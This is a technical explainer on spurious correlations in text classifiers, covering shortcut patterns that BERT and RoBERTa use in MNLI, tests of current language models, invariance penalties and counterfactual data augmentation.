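The table lists the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT, in points | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
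|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words above 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
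| Word such as "never" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is", "was" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
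| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The patterns are variations on word overlap, negation and length, three features researchers already knew about. Rediscovering them is good evidence that the search works, but not that it would find unfamiliar shortcuts.

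Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the bottom row as a sign that a strong correlation does not always lead a model to use a feature. The evidence is weak. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than it did for two of the patterns that passed, but the test used only 27 edited pairs, probably too few to detect an effect of that size.

### How far to trust the edits

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label, including 45 of the 50 for MNLI. If the other 10% of MNLI edits had turned entailments into neutral pairs, a perfect model would lower its probability of entailment by about 10 points on average, which is as large as several of the effects in the table. The true distortion is probably smaller, since the five cases were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely". RoBERTa's predictions also changed little on three of the patterns after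 the same edits, so changes in meaning probably don't explain BERT's larger drops on those patterns.

Some edits leave in a pattern that the rule counts as removed. In one example, GPT-4o rewrote a hypothesis containing "neither" and "no one" to say that temples "cannot" take a certain form. The edit counted as removing negation because the rule's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". Edits can also remove several patterns at once. The temple edit eliminated four, so the whole effect could be attributed to each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the measured change as an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution.

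On sentiment, the method found patterns such as "superb" in positive reviews and "terrible" in negative ones. It found no sign that BERT used any of the five patterns it could test on one dataset or the eight on another, and average changes were below 1 point. BERT may still use such words, because the edited reviews had to express the same sentiment and so presumably contained other words that led to the same prediction.

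The confirmed patterns were also useful for retraining. The best method raised BERT's score on HANS from 52.41% to 64.99% and RoBERTa's by 4.08 points. Much of the improvement doesn't seem to require the full search. With one training method, BERT reached 60.5% using patterns from a simple word count and 63.8% using UNMASK's patterns, although the word-count figure comes from a single training run.

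Ravuru and Srivastava also tried CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They measured worst-group accuracy across 16 combinations of toxicity and the identity a comment mentions, such as a religion. Ordinary training reached 59.0% with BERT and 55.7% with RoBERTa. Retraining the last layer with UNMASK's patterns raised these to 71.8% and 72.1%, close to the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with hand-labelled groups. The method still needs human judgement, because the pattern with the largest effect on predictions was insults such as "idiot", which many people would consider legitimate evidence of toxicity.

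With another training method, UNMASK's patterns gave an average accuracy across the 16 groups within 0.6 points of that from simpler searches. But for all eight identities, UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy on non-toxic comments and lower accuracy on toxic ones.

### Whether current models still use these features

Larger models make fewer of these errors, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many still respond to spurious features. The best evidence on inference comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who tested eight language models by prompting them, without training them on the task, on newly written pairs that none of the models could have seen. Some pairs followed MNLI's writing instructions, and others avoided its known give-away words.

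They then removed all the nouns, which takes away much of the meaning but leaves words like "not". In a separate test they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" as well. To compare models, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each one kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy after removal − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With three labels, a model that falls from 93.3% to 63.3% has R = 50. The results for six of the models were:

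| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cues avoided | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without cue words when the nouns were removed. In the seven models also tested with the cue words removed, this advantage reversed, as one would expect if the models used those words. But all eight scored 93% to 98% on the intact pairs without cue words, so they didn't need the cues to draw the right conclusion. People may also fall back on such cues when half the sentence is missing. The set is small, with 168 MNLI-style pairs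 and 148 others, and the pairs without cue words had longer hypotheses, which may account for part of the difference.

On the original MNLI, the eight models kept 36% to 70% of their performance without nouns, compared with 72% for a RoBERTa model trained on the task. Raw accuracy would have been misleading for some models. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs and seemed to keep only 22% of its performance. Correcting for its preference for one answer raised the figure to 49%.

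Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, can teach a model a shortcut it didn't need. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews with a marker on every negative review and no positive one. Its accuracy on balanced test data fell from 87% to about 51%. They also found accuracy gaps between groups in three fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on MNLI, CivilComments and two other datasets.

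Prompted models can also carry over spurious associations from their earlier training. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model about drug use in medical notes. The model wrongly reported drug use in 66% of the relevant notes that recorded alcohol use, compared with 29% of those that didn't. A smaller Llama model fine-tuned on such notes still had rates of 32% and 12%. Both comparisons are between different notes, so alcohol may not explain the whole difference.

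Shortcuts can involve grammar as well as words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm what data those models were trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

Results were mixed for Grok 4.7, the only model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study that reasoned before answering. With nouns removed, it kept 43% of its performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, while the other models kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI. But on the new MNLI-style pairs, Grok's accuracy fell 23 points less for pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than for the rest, so reasoning had not stopped it from benefiting from cues in the hypothesis.

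## Choosing a training penalty that fits the annotation direction

If tests show that a model relies on a spurious feature, one remedy is to add a penalty for this reliance to the training objective. Veitch and colleagues proposed two such penalties and showed that the right choice depends on how the feature became associated with the label. The wrong penalty can lower accuracy and even make a model more sensitive to the feature.

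### What counterfactual invariance requires

Let S be the spurious feature, and let X(s) be the text that would have existed if S had been s and all else had been equal. A model f is counterfactually invariant to S if its prediction is the same in every such version:

f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′

The edits in the previous section were attempts to produce pairs like X(s) and X(s′). Most training texts have no second version, and writing one automatically is hard when the feature is something like tone. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a consequence of invariance that an analyst can measure in ordinary data.

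The first step is to divide the text into three parts. Suppose the task is to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and the feature is the review's tone.

- One part affects the votes but does not depend on the tone, such as the topic. Call it W.
- Another part depends on the tone but does not affect the votes, such as the choice between two equally informative adjectives.
- The remaining part depends on the tone and also affects the votes, such as the extra detail that an enthusiastic reviewer adds.

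In an anticausal task the label influences the text instead, but the text divides into parts in the same way. If the label is a film's rating and the feature is its genre, the name "Adam Sandler" could belong to the part connected to both, because he might appear in good comedies but bad films of other genres. The parts are only needed for working out what properties an invariant model's predictions must have, so nobody has to find them in actual sentences.

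Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious if the rest of the text adds no information about the label once W and S are known.

### Which independence follows

An invariant model can use only W, so any independence between W and S must also hold between the model's predictions and S.

In an anticausal task, the label produces W, and W has no other connection to the feature. Among texts with the same label, W and S are therefore independent. In symbols, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among examples with the same":

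f(X) ⊥ S | Y

In a causal task with confounding, W and the hidden variable both influence the label, but W is unrelated to S. The predictions should then be independent of the feature across the whole dataset:

f(X) ⊥ S

Comparing only reviews with the same label would be a mistake here, because it creates an association between a review's content and its tone. If a review with poor content still got many votes, it was probably a book review, and so probably upbeat.

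In a causal task with selection, the filtering links W to S within the dataset only through the label, so comparing texts with the same label removes the link. This works only if the association is purely spurious. Otherwise the feature also influences the label through the text, and holding the label fixed creates an association, as it does under confounding.

A causal task can also contain a feature that the label produced, such as the words that Grunenwald and colleagues inserted into news articles. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) derive the independence condition for this case and prove that no single condition is valid for every source of correlation.

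| Task | Source of the correlation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Any of the three | Conditional |
| Causal | Confounding | Marginal |
| Causal | Selection, if purely spurious | Conditional |
| Causal | The label produced the feature | Conditional |

The theorem of Veitch and colleagues offers no condition for causal data with both confounding and selection.

In the two-cue task from the first section, the data are identical whether writers wrote texts for a given label or a compiler filtered texts that were already labelled. The conditional penalty is the right choice in both cases, so an analyst can choose correctly without knowing which process produced the data.

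### The two penalties

Both penalties use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, define it as the largest difference that any function h from a chosen class H can show between the two averages:

MMD(P, Q) = max over h in H of (E_P[h] − E_Q[h])

With a suitable class of smooth functions, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. In practice, nobody has to search through the functions, because an equivalent formula uses a similarity score k, which is highest for identical predictions and falls as they move apart:

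MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are predictions for two texts from one group, and b and b′ are predictions for two texts from the other. The value is large when predictions are more similar within groups than between them.

For a label and a feature with two values each, the penalties are:

Marginal penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | S = +1), P(f(X) | S = −1) )

Conditional penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | S = +1, Y = +1), P(f(X) | S = −1, Y = +1) ) + MMD( P(f(X) | S = +1, Y = −1), P(f(X) | S = −1, Y = −1) )

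Training then minimises the usual prediction loss plus λ times the chosen penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. The analyst needs to know S for the training texts, but the finished model takes only the text as input.

### What a mismatch costs

In the two-cue task, the genuine cue G agrees with the label in 75% of texts, and the feature S agrees with it in 90%. The best robust model follows G. The table shows how often it predicts +1.

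| Texts | Feature is +1 | Feature is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 30% |
| Label is +1 | 75% | 75% |
| Label is −1 | 25% | 25% |

The model ignores the feature, but its predictions still correlate with the feature because the cue and the feature both correlate with the label. The gap between 70% and 30% makes the marginal penalty positive, while the conditional penalty is zero.

To remove the gap, a model has to use the feature in reverse. One way is to predict −1 for some texts in which the cue and the feature are both +1, even though 96% of those texts are labeled +1. No model that fully satisfies the marginal condition can score above 56% on the training distribution. A model can satisfy the conditional condition in this task only by ignoring the feature, and the best model that does so scores 75%.

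The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose G is now the quality of a review's content and U is the type of product, which is unrelated to G. Tone matches the type of product exactly, so S = U. With invented numbers, the probability that readers find a review helpful is:

| | Book (S = +1) | Clothing (S = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Good content | 90% | 60% |
| Poor content | 40% | 10% |

A model that follows the content is right 75% of the time and predicts "helpful" equally often for both tones, so the marginal penalty is zero. But among reviews that readers did find helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 69% of the upbeat ones and 86% of the others. The conditional penalty pushes the model to close this gap. The most accurate model with a conditional penalty of zero scores 73.6%, but it has to use the tone to bring the penalty to zero. The loss of accuracy is small in this example, so an analyst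 who checked accuracy only on data like the training data might not notice that the conditional penalty was the wrong choice.

### The guarantee under shift

Veitch and colleagues consider shifts in which the association between the feature and the label changes because the distribution of the hidden variable or the rule for selecting the dataset changes. For example, books might be rare in the training data but common in the data the model sees in use. The causal relationships and the overall label frequencies, P(Y), must stay the same.

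Under these conditions, they prove that the invariant model with the lowest average loss in training also has the lowest loss of any invariant model in the new setting. Nobody needs texts from the new setting to find it. The further assumptions depend on the data:

| Data | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| Anticausal | None |
| Causal with selection | The association is purely spurious and there is no confounding |
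| Causal with confounding | The association is purely spurious, there is no selection, and the effects of W and the hidden variable add up |

For anticausal data the proof rests on Bayes' rule:

P(Y | W) = P(W | Y) × P(Y) / P(W)

Neither the hidden variable nor the selection rule affects how W depends on the label Y, so P(W | Y) stays the same, and P(Y) stays the same by assumption. The best prediction of Y from W is therefore the same in both settings.

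Causal data with confounding requires the extra assumption that effects add up, because the hidden variable might otherwise change how W affects the label. If book buyers voted for long reviews and clothing buyers for short ones, a new mix of products would change the relationship between length and votes, and the model could not have learned the new relationship from the old data.

The theorem compares only invariant models. Veitch and colleagues show that the best of these also has the lowest worst-case loss of any model if the association is purely spurious and every value of the feature occurs with more than one label. If the association is not purely spurious, another model may have a lower worst-case loss. In their example, a text contains a certain mark only when the label and the feature are both positive. A text with the mark therefore has a positive label in every setting, but an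 invariant model cannot use the mark, because changing the feature would remove it.

A penalty enforces independence, which is weaker than full invariance, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the resulting model. Makar and D'Amour prove a more directly useful result for anticausal data with no interaction between label and feature. If predictions are independent of the feature within each label, the average loss stays the same however the association between label and feature changes. This is because the average loss is a weighted average over the four combinations of label and feature, and independence makes the loss equal for both feature values within each label, so changing the proportions of those values has no effect. The loss can still be high, since a model that always gives the same answer also satisfies the condition.

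The guarantee does not cover the company that checks summaries with an MNLI model, because the share of contradictions and the way people write them will probably both change.

### Why the 2012 argument seems to point the other way

Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) argued that causal tasks should be easier than anticausal tasks under distribution shift, but the guarantee of Veitch and colleagues needs fewer assumptions for anticausal tasks. The two results concern different shifts. Schölkopf and colleagues considered a change in the mix of texts, P(X), and assumed that no hidden variable influences both text and label.

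The 2021 guarantee covers changes in the association between the label and a feature of the text when P(Y) stays fixed. Under confounding, the hidden variable influences the label directly, so P(Y | X) can change even in a causal task. In an anticausal task, fixing P(Y) removes the change in label frequencies that made prediction harder in the 2012 argument. Which direction is safer therefore depends on what is likely to change.

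### The original experiments

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a 2018 model, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In the most controlled test, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", choosing each review's suffix by coin flip. The label was whether the review had at least four stars. They resampled the reviews so that suffix and label matched in only 30% of cases, and later swapped the suffixes to see whether predictions changed.

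With the best conditional penalty, 1.4% of predicted labels changed, compared with 2.8% with the best marginal one. A strong marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to the suffix, but it greatly reduced accuracy. The researchers classed star ratings as anticausal, which the work on the order of ratings and reviews showed is debatable. This probably doesn't matter here, because they created the association by selection, which calls for the conditional penalty whichever the annotation direction.

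Two other tests used sentiment as the feature, counting reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. In the causal task, the model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful. In the anticausal task, it predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". The label matched the sentiment in 30% of training reviews, and the researchers varied this share in the test sets. They also swapped positive and negative adjectives to measure directly how sensitive the model was to sentiment.

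Models trained without a penalty learned to use sentiment, and their accuracy fell steeply as the association between sentiment and label reversed. On the helpfulness task, accuracy was below chance when label and sentiment matched in 80% of reviews. The penalty that fitted the causal structure gave the best accuracy under shift on both tasks, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training data. It also made predictions less sensitive to the swapped adjectives. On the anticausal task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive, as the two-cue calculation would suggest for a model that uses the feature in reverse.

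The researchers created the confounding in the helpfulness test artificially, by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. The star rating therefore influenced the label directly instead of sharing a hidden cause with it, and the meaning of "helpful" changed from one test set to the next. The result supports the marginal penalty, but a test with a naturally occurring hidden variable would be more convincing.

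On MNLI, the feature was the presence of a negation word. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

### Later tests of the penalties

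*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) tested two versions of a related conditional penalty with BERT, one that uses labels for the spurious feature and one that doesn't. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of a method that trains on whichever group has the highest loss.

| Method | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, overall | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, overall |
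|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 81.5 | 56.3 | 91.1 |
| Conditional penalty | 70.6 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 90.2 |
| Conditional penalty without feature labels | 67.4 | 81.3 | 62.9 | 92.7 |
| Training on the worst group | 70.3 | 81.8 | 65.1 | 88.8 |

The gain on CivilComments is large, but the gain on MNLI is only four points, about the same as the difference between ordinary BERT's worst-group scores in this study and in UNMASK. The penalty also raised accuracy from 66.6% to 70.6% on neutral pairs with negation but lowered it from 81.4% to 76.5% on entailments with negation.

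Kaur and colleagues tested matching and mismatched conditions on images of toys in which the lighting predicted the type of toy. The images came from several environments, or data sources, that contained different toys. Here the correct condition must hold within each combination of label and environment.

| Predictions independent of lighting… | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|
| not enforced (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
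| overall | 72.7% |
| within each environment | 76.2% |
| within each label | 79.7% |
| within each label and environment | 85.4% |

Even the worst choice of condition beat ordinary training here. But the researchers tuned the models on data that resembled the test data, which someone preparing for an unknown shift would not have. Accuracy was also much more sensitive to the strength of a mismatched penalty than to that of a matched one, and it fell below 40% when the mismatched penalty was too strong.

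In practice, the conditional penalty may not fully remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Makar and D'Amour found this when predicting pneumonia from chest X-rays. They sampled the training data so that 90% of patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. Ordinary training gave the best results on data similar to the training set, but performance fell quickly as the association between sex and pneumonia changed. The marginal penalty produced a model that used sex in the opposite direction to the association in the training data. The conditional penalty fitted the causal structure, but the model trained with it still relied on sex to some extent.

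The cause was probably the small number of examples in each comparison. Training processed 64 images at a time, of which 30% showed pneumonia, so an average batch had only about two men with the disease, far too few to estimate their distribution reliably. The same problem affects text. In the MNLI split described earlier, a batch of 1,024 pairs (the size Veitch and colleagues used) would contain about eight entailments with a negation word, and a batch of 32 would usually contain none.

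Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, had developed an alternative that avoids splitting the batch by label. It gives each example the weight

P(Y) × P(S) / P(Y, S)

and applies a marginal penalty to the weighted data. The weights make label and feature independent, which removes the conflict between the marginal penalty and a good model in an anticausal task. In the two-cue task, the rates of 70% and 30% both become 50%. This version gave the most stable results on the X-rays. Makar and D'Amour suggest switching to it when the estimated conditional penalty differs greatly between training and validation data, although very unequal groups can make the weights unreliable too.

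Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that weighting is risky for causal data with confounding. In the example of books and clothing, a model that follows the content predicts "helpful" for half of the reviews in each tone. After weighting, the shares become 42% and 58%, so the marginal penalty would now count against a good model. For such data, Schrouff and colleagues recommend applying the penalty without balancing first.

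They also show that the conditional penalty can fail on anticausal data when a second, unmeasured feature correlates with the label. For example, a model that no longer relies on negation could still use sentence length.

Continuous features, such as length itself, are harder to handle because few texts share exactly the same value. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) reports that an existing method for them must refit two regressions for every batch, and proposes one that needs less computation. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) uses a simpler check, which requires only that two quantities have no average linear relationship within each label. This check is easy to compute but misses more complicated forms of dependence.

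Newer work applies invariance to models that write open-ended answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. The researchers found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. Because they had both versions of each prompt, they could train the model to answer both equally well instead of relying on an independence condition. This reduced the differences while preserving overall quality. The dataset also marks pairs where race or gender is relevant to the answer, so that training does not make the model ignore it there. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the independence penalty to reward models.

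### What the penalties cannot ensure

A model can satisfy the independence condition without being invariant. Suppose a model outputs the feature's value for half of the texts and the opposite value for the other half. Its predictions are independent of the feature, yet changing the feature would change every prediction. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a similar construction to prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees a minimum share of predictions that would stay the same if the feature changed.

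This seems to conflict with *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023). If S is a protected characteristic such as race, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group. The marginal condition is demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The conditional one is equalised odds, which requires equal rates among people with the same true label. Anthis and Veitch show that in certain causal settings a model is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies the matching group criterion.

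Their result assumes that causal effects do not happen to cancel out, as they do in the model that copies the feature half of the time. This assumption is often reasonable for a process in the world, but it is less safe for a model trained with a penalty, because training can make the penalty small by making effects cancel. So an analyst should still test the trained model with edited texts, as Veitch and colleagues did.

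Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the feature doesn't affect. If the feature affects everything, the predictor has to be constant. This could be a problem for a feature like dialect, which may influence most of a text, but it isn't one for a suffix on "the", which doesn't change the other words.

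The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose, because accuracy on data like the training data always favours a weak one. Makar and D'Amour first discard every setting for which the penalty on validation data differs significantly from zero, then choose the remaining setting with the lowest prediction loss. This method needs no data from the new distribution, but it needs enough validation examples in the rarest group to detect a difference.

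Finally, both penalties can discard useful information when the feature is related to the meaning of the text. Veitch and colleagues assume that W and S have no common cause, and acknowledge that their method is too conservative when they do. The earlier example of readers who respond only to the meaning breaks this assumption, because the feature matched the cue in 90% of texts. A model that follows the cue predicts +1 for 90% of texts with the feature and 10% of those without it. Among texts labelled +1, it predicts +1 for 96% of those with the feature and 25% of those without it. Either penalty would therefore push the model away from the best predictor, which ordinary training can find without a penalty.

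Anthis and Veitch identify a different condition for data in which entry depended on the text and the feature but not directly on the label. Among texts that receive the same prediction, the label should be independent of the feature:

Y ⊥ S | f(X)

The model that follows the cue is calibrated across groups, because its predictions are right 75% of the time whatever the value of the feature.

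## Rebalancing and rewriting the training texts

An analyst can also keep the training objective and change the data so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The easiest way is to give more weight to the examples in which the feature and the label don't match. The alternative is to produce more of those examples, usually by editing existing texts.

### The cost of reweighting

Reweighting uses the weights from the previous section, P(Y) × P(S) / P(Y, S). In the two-cue task, a text gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, if its feature matches its label, and 0.25 / 0.05, or 5, if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 texts, the 900 that match then count as 500, and so do the 100 that don't. The feature matches the label in half of the weighted data, so the best predictor follows the genuine cue.

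The drawback is that half of the total weight now rests on 100 texts. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give averages of about the same precision:

Effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778, or 360. When the two labels are equally common and the feature agrees with the label in a proportion p of the texts, the formula simplifies to 4p(1 − p) times the number of texts.

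| Agreement between feature and label | Weight of a matching text | Weight of any other text | Effective size of 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.67 | 2 | 750 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |
| 100% | 0.50 | no such texts | cannot reweight |

So the drawbacks of reweighting are greatest when the correlation is strong, which is also when a model is most likely to rely on the feature. The problem is milder in MNLI. By the figures given earlier, an entailment with a negation word would get a weight of only about 3, because negation is rare in the dataset as a whole. But there are only about 1,500 such examples, and a large model might memorise them instead of learning to interpret negation properly. Reweighting is also risky for causal data with confounding, as Schrouff and colleagues warned.

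### Two kinds of rewriting

Rewriting fills the gaps with new texts, and an editor can do this by changing either the meaning or the spurious feature. Take the positive review "This horror film is gripping", in data where horror films mostly get bad reviews:

| Type of edit | Edited text | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Change the meaning and reverse the label | This horror film is tedious | Negative |
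| Change the feature and keep the label | This romantic comedy is gripping | Positive |

Applying either edit to every text breaks the correlation. In the two-cue task, the feature agrees with the label in 90% of the originals and 10% of the edited copies, so it agrees in 50% of the combined set, and no text needs a large weight.

An editor can rewrite a text to reverse its label without knowing which features are spurious, so this method is useful when nobody has found them yet. But the editor has to write text to fit a given label, which is how MNLI acquired its artifacts. Edits that change a spurious feature but keep the label require someone to identify that feature first.

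Edits that keep the label can also suit both annotation directions. In the earlier example of books and clothing, suppose an editor reverses the tone of every review and keeps its votes. Reviews with good content are then labeled "helpful" 75% of the time in either tone, so ordinary training leads to the model that follows the content, and nobody has to choose between a marginal and a conditional penalty. This works only if the edit changes nothing that affected the votes. If a more enthusiastic version also contained more detail, its old label might be wrong.

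### Paying people to reverse the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers edit about 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite sentiment label fit, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scenes in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edit took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65.

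The table gives accuracy, in percent, for a simple model that uses only word frequencies and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Simple model, original reviews | Simple model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

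The simple model had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Editors left such words in place, so the words appeared with both labels in the combined data and lost their predictive value. Even before training on the combined data, BERT had much less trouble with the edited reviews than the simple model did.

The same workers edited the test reviews and the training reviews, so high scores on the edited test reviews could partly come from learning the workers' style. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Results on other sources are better evidence. Training BERT on the combined data instead of 3,400 originals raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Across five types of model and these three sources, the combined data gave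 higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. The resulting set had 8,300 pairs, including the originals. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 44.0% on ordinary SNLI after training on this set, compared with 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The hypotheses in the new set were therefore much less predictive of the label.

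However, less revealing hypotheses did not make full inference models more robust. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and on equally large samples of ordinary SNLI, then tested it on MNLI. Training on the edited set gave better results than training on only the 1,700 unedited originals it was built from, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples.

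One challenge set adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which inserts a negation without changing the answer. On this set, models trained on the edited data did worse than models trained on ordinary SNLI, and even worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The edited pairs also repeated a lot of text, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample. If an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, as other research suggested, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

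### The cues that editors leave alone

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise describes two children eating a pizza and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. An editor can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". Training a model on only the verb change doesn't teach it that numbers also matter.

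Always editing the same cue can teach a model to ignore other genuine cues. Suppose that texts contain two genuine cues, each agreeing with the label 75% of the time, and that editors always reverse the label by changing the same one. In the edited copies, the unchanged cue agrees with the new label only 25% of the time. Over originals and copies together, it agrees 50% of the time, just like the spurious feature, so the model learns to ignore it too. Joshi and He prove that, for a linear model, training with such edits can be worse than training without them if the edited cues carry a small enough part of the genuine signal.

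They then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set. The table gives percent accuracy on four types of test edits.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantities changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
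| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit raised accuracy on that type but lowered it on the other three. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases, a broader category, generalized better. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the edits covered more types, with the size of the training set fixed.

This may also explain why the sentiment results looked better than the inference results. Edited SNLI pairs improved performance on MNLI only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, because larger samples of ordinary data contain many genuine cues that the editors never changed. The benefit is also smaller when the starting model is stronger. In one comparison, replacing ordinary SNLI pairs with edited ones raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

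The edits also strengthened an old artifact, since contradictions made up a larger share of the pairs with negation after editing than before. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones. This is unsurprising, because the editors, like the original SNLI workers, were writing to fit a label.

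### Automatic edits that reverse the label

Programs can make such edits with less human work. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, looked for pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". They treated the words that differed as likely causes of the label and replaced them with antonyms throughout the training data. In e-book reviews, "free" was a sign of a bad review. The program changed "boring" to "interesting" in a review of a free book, so that "free" occurred with both labels. When people supplied about 50 of the sentiment words, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained with 1,700 hand-edited reviews.

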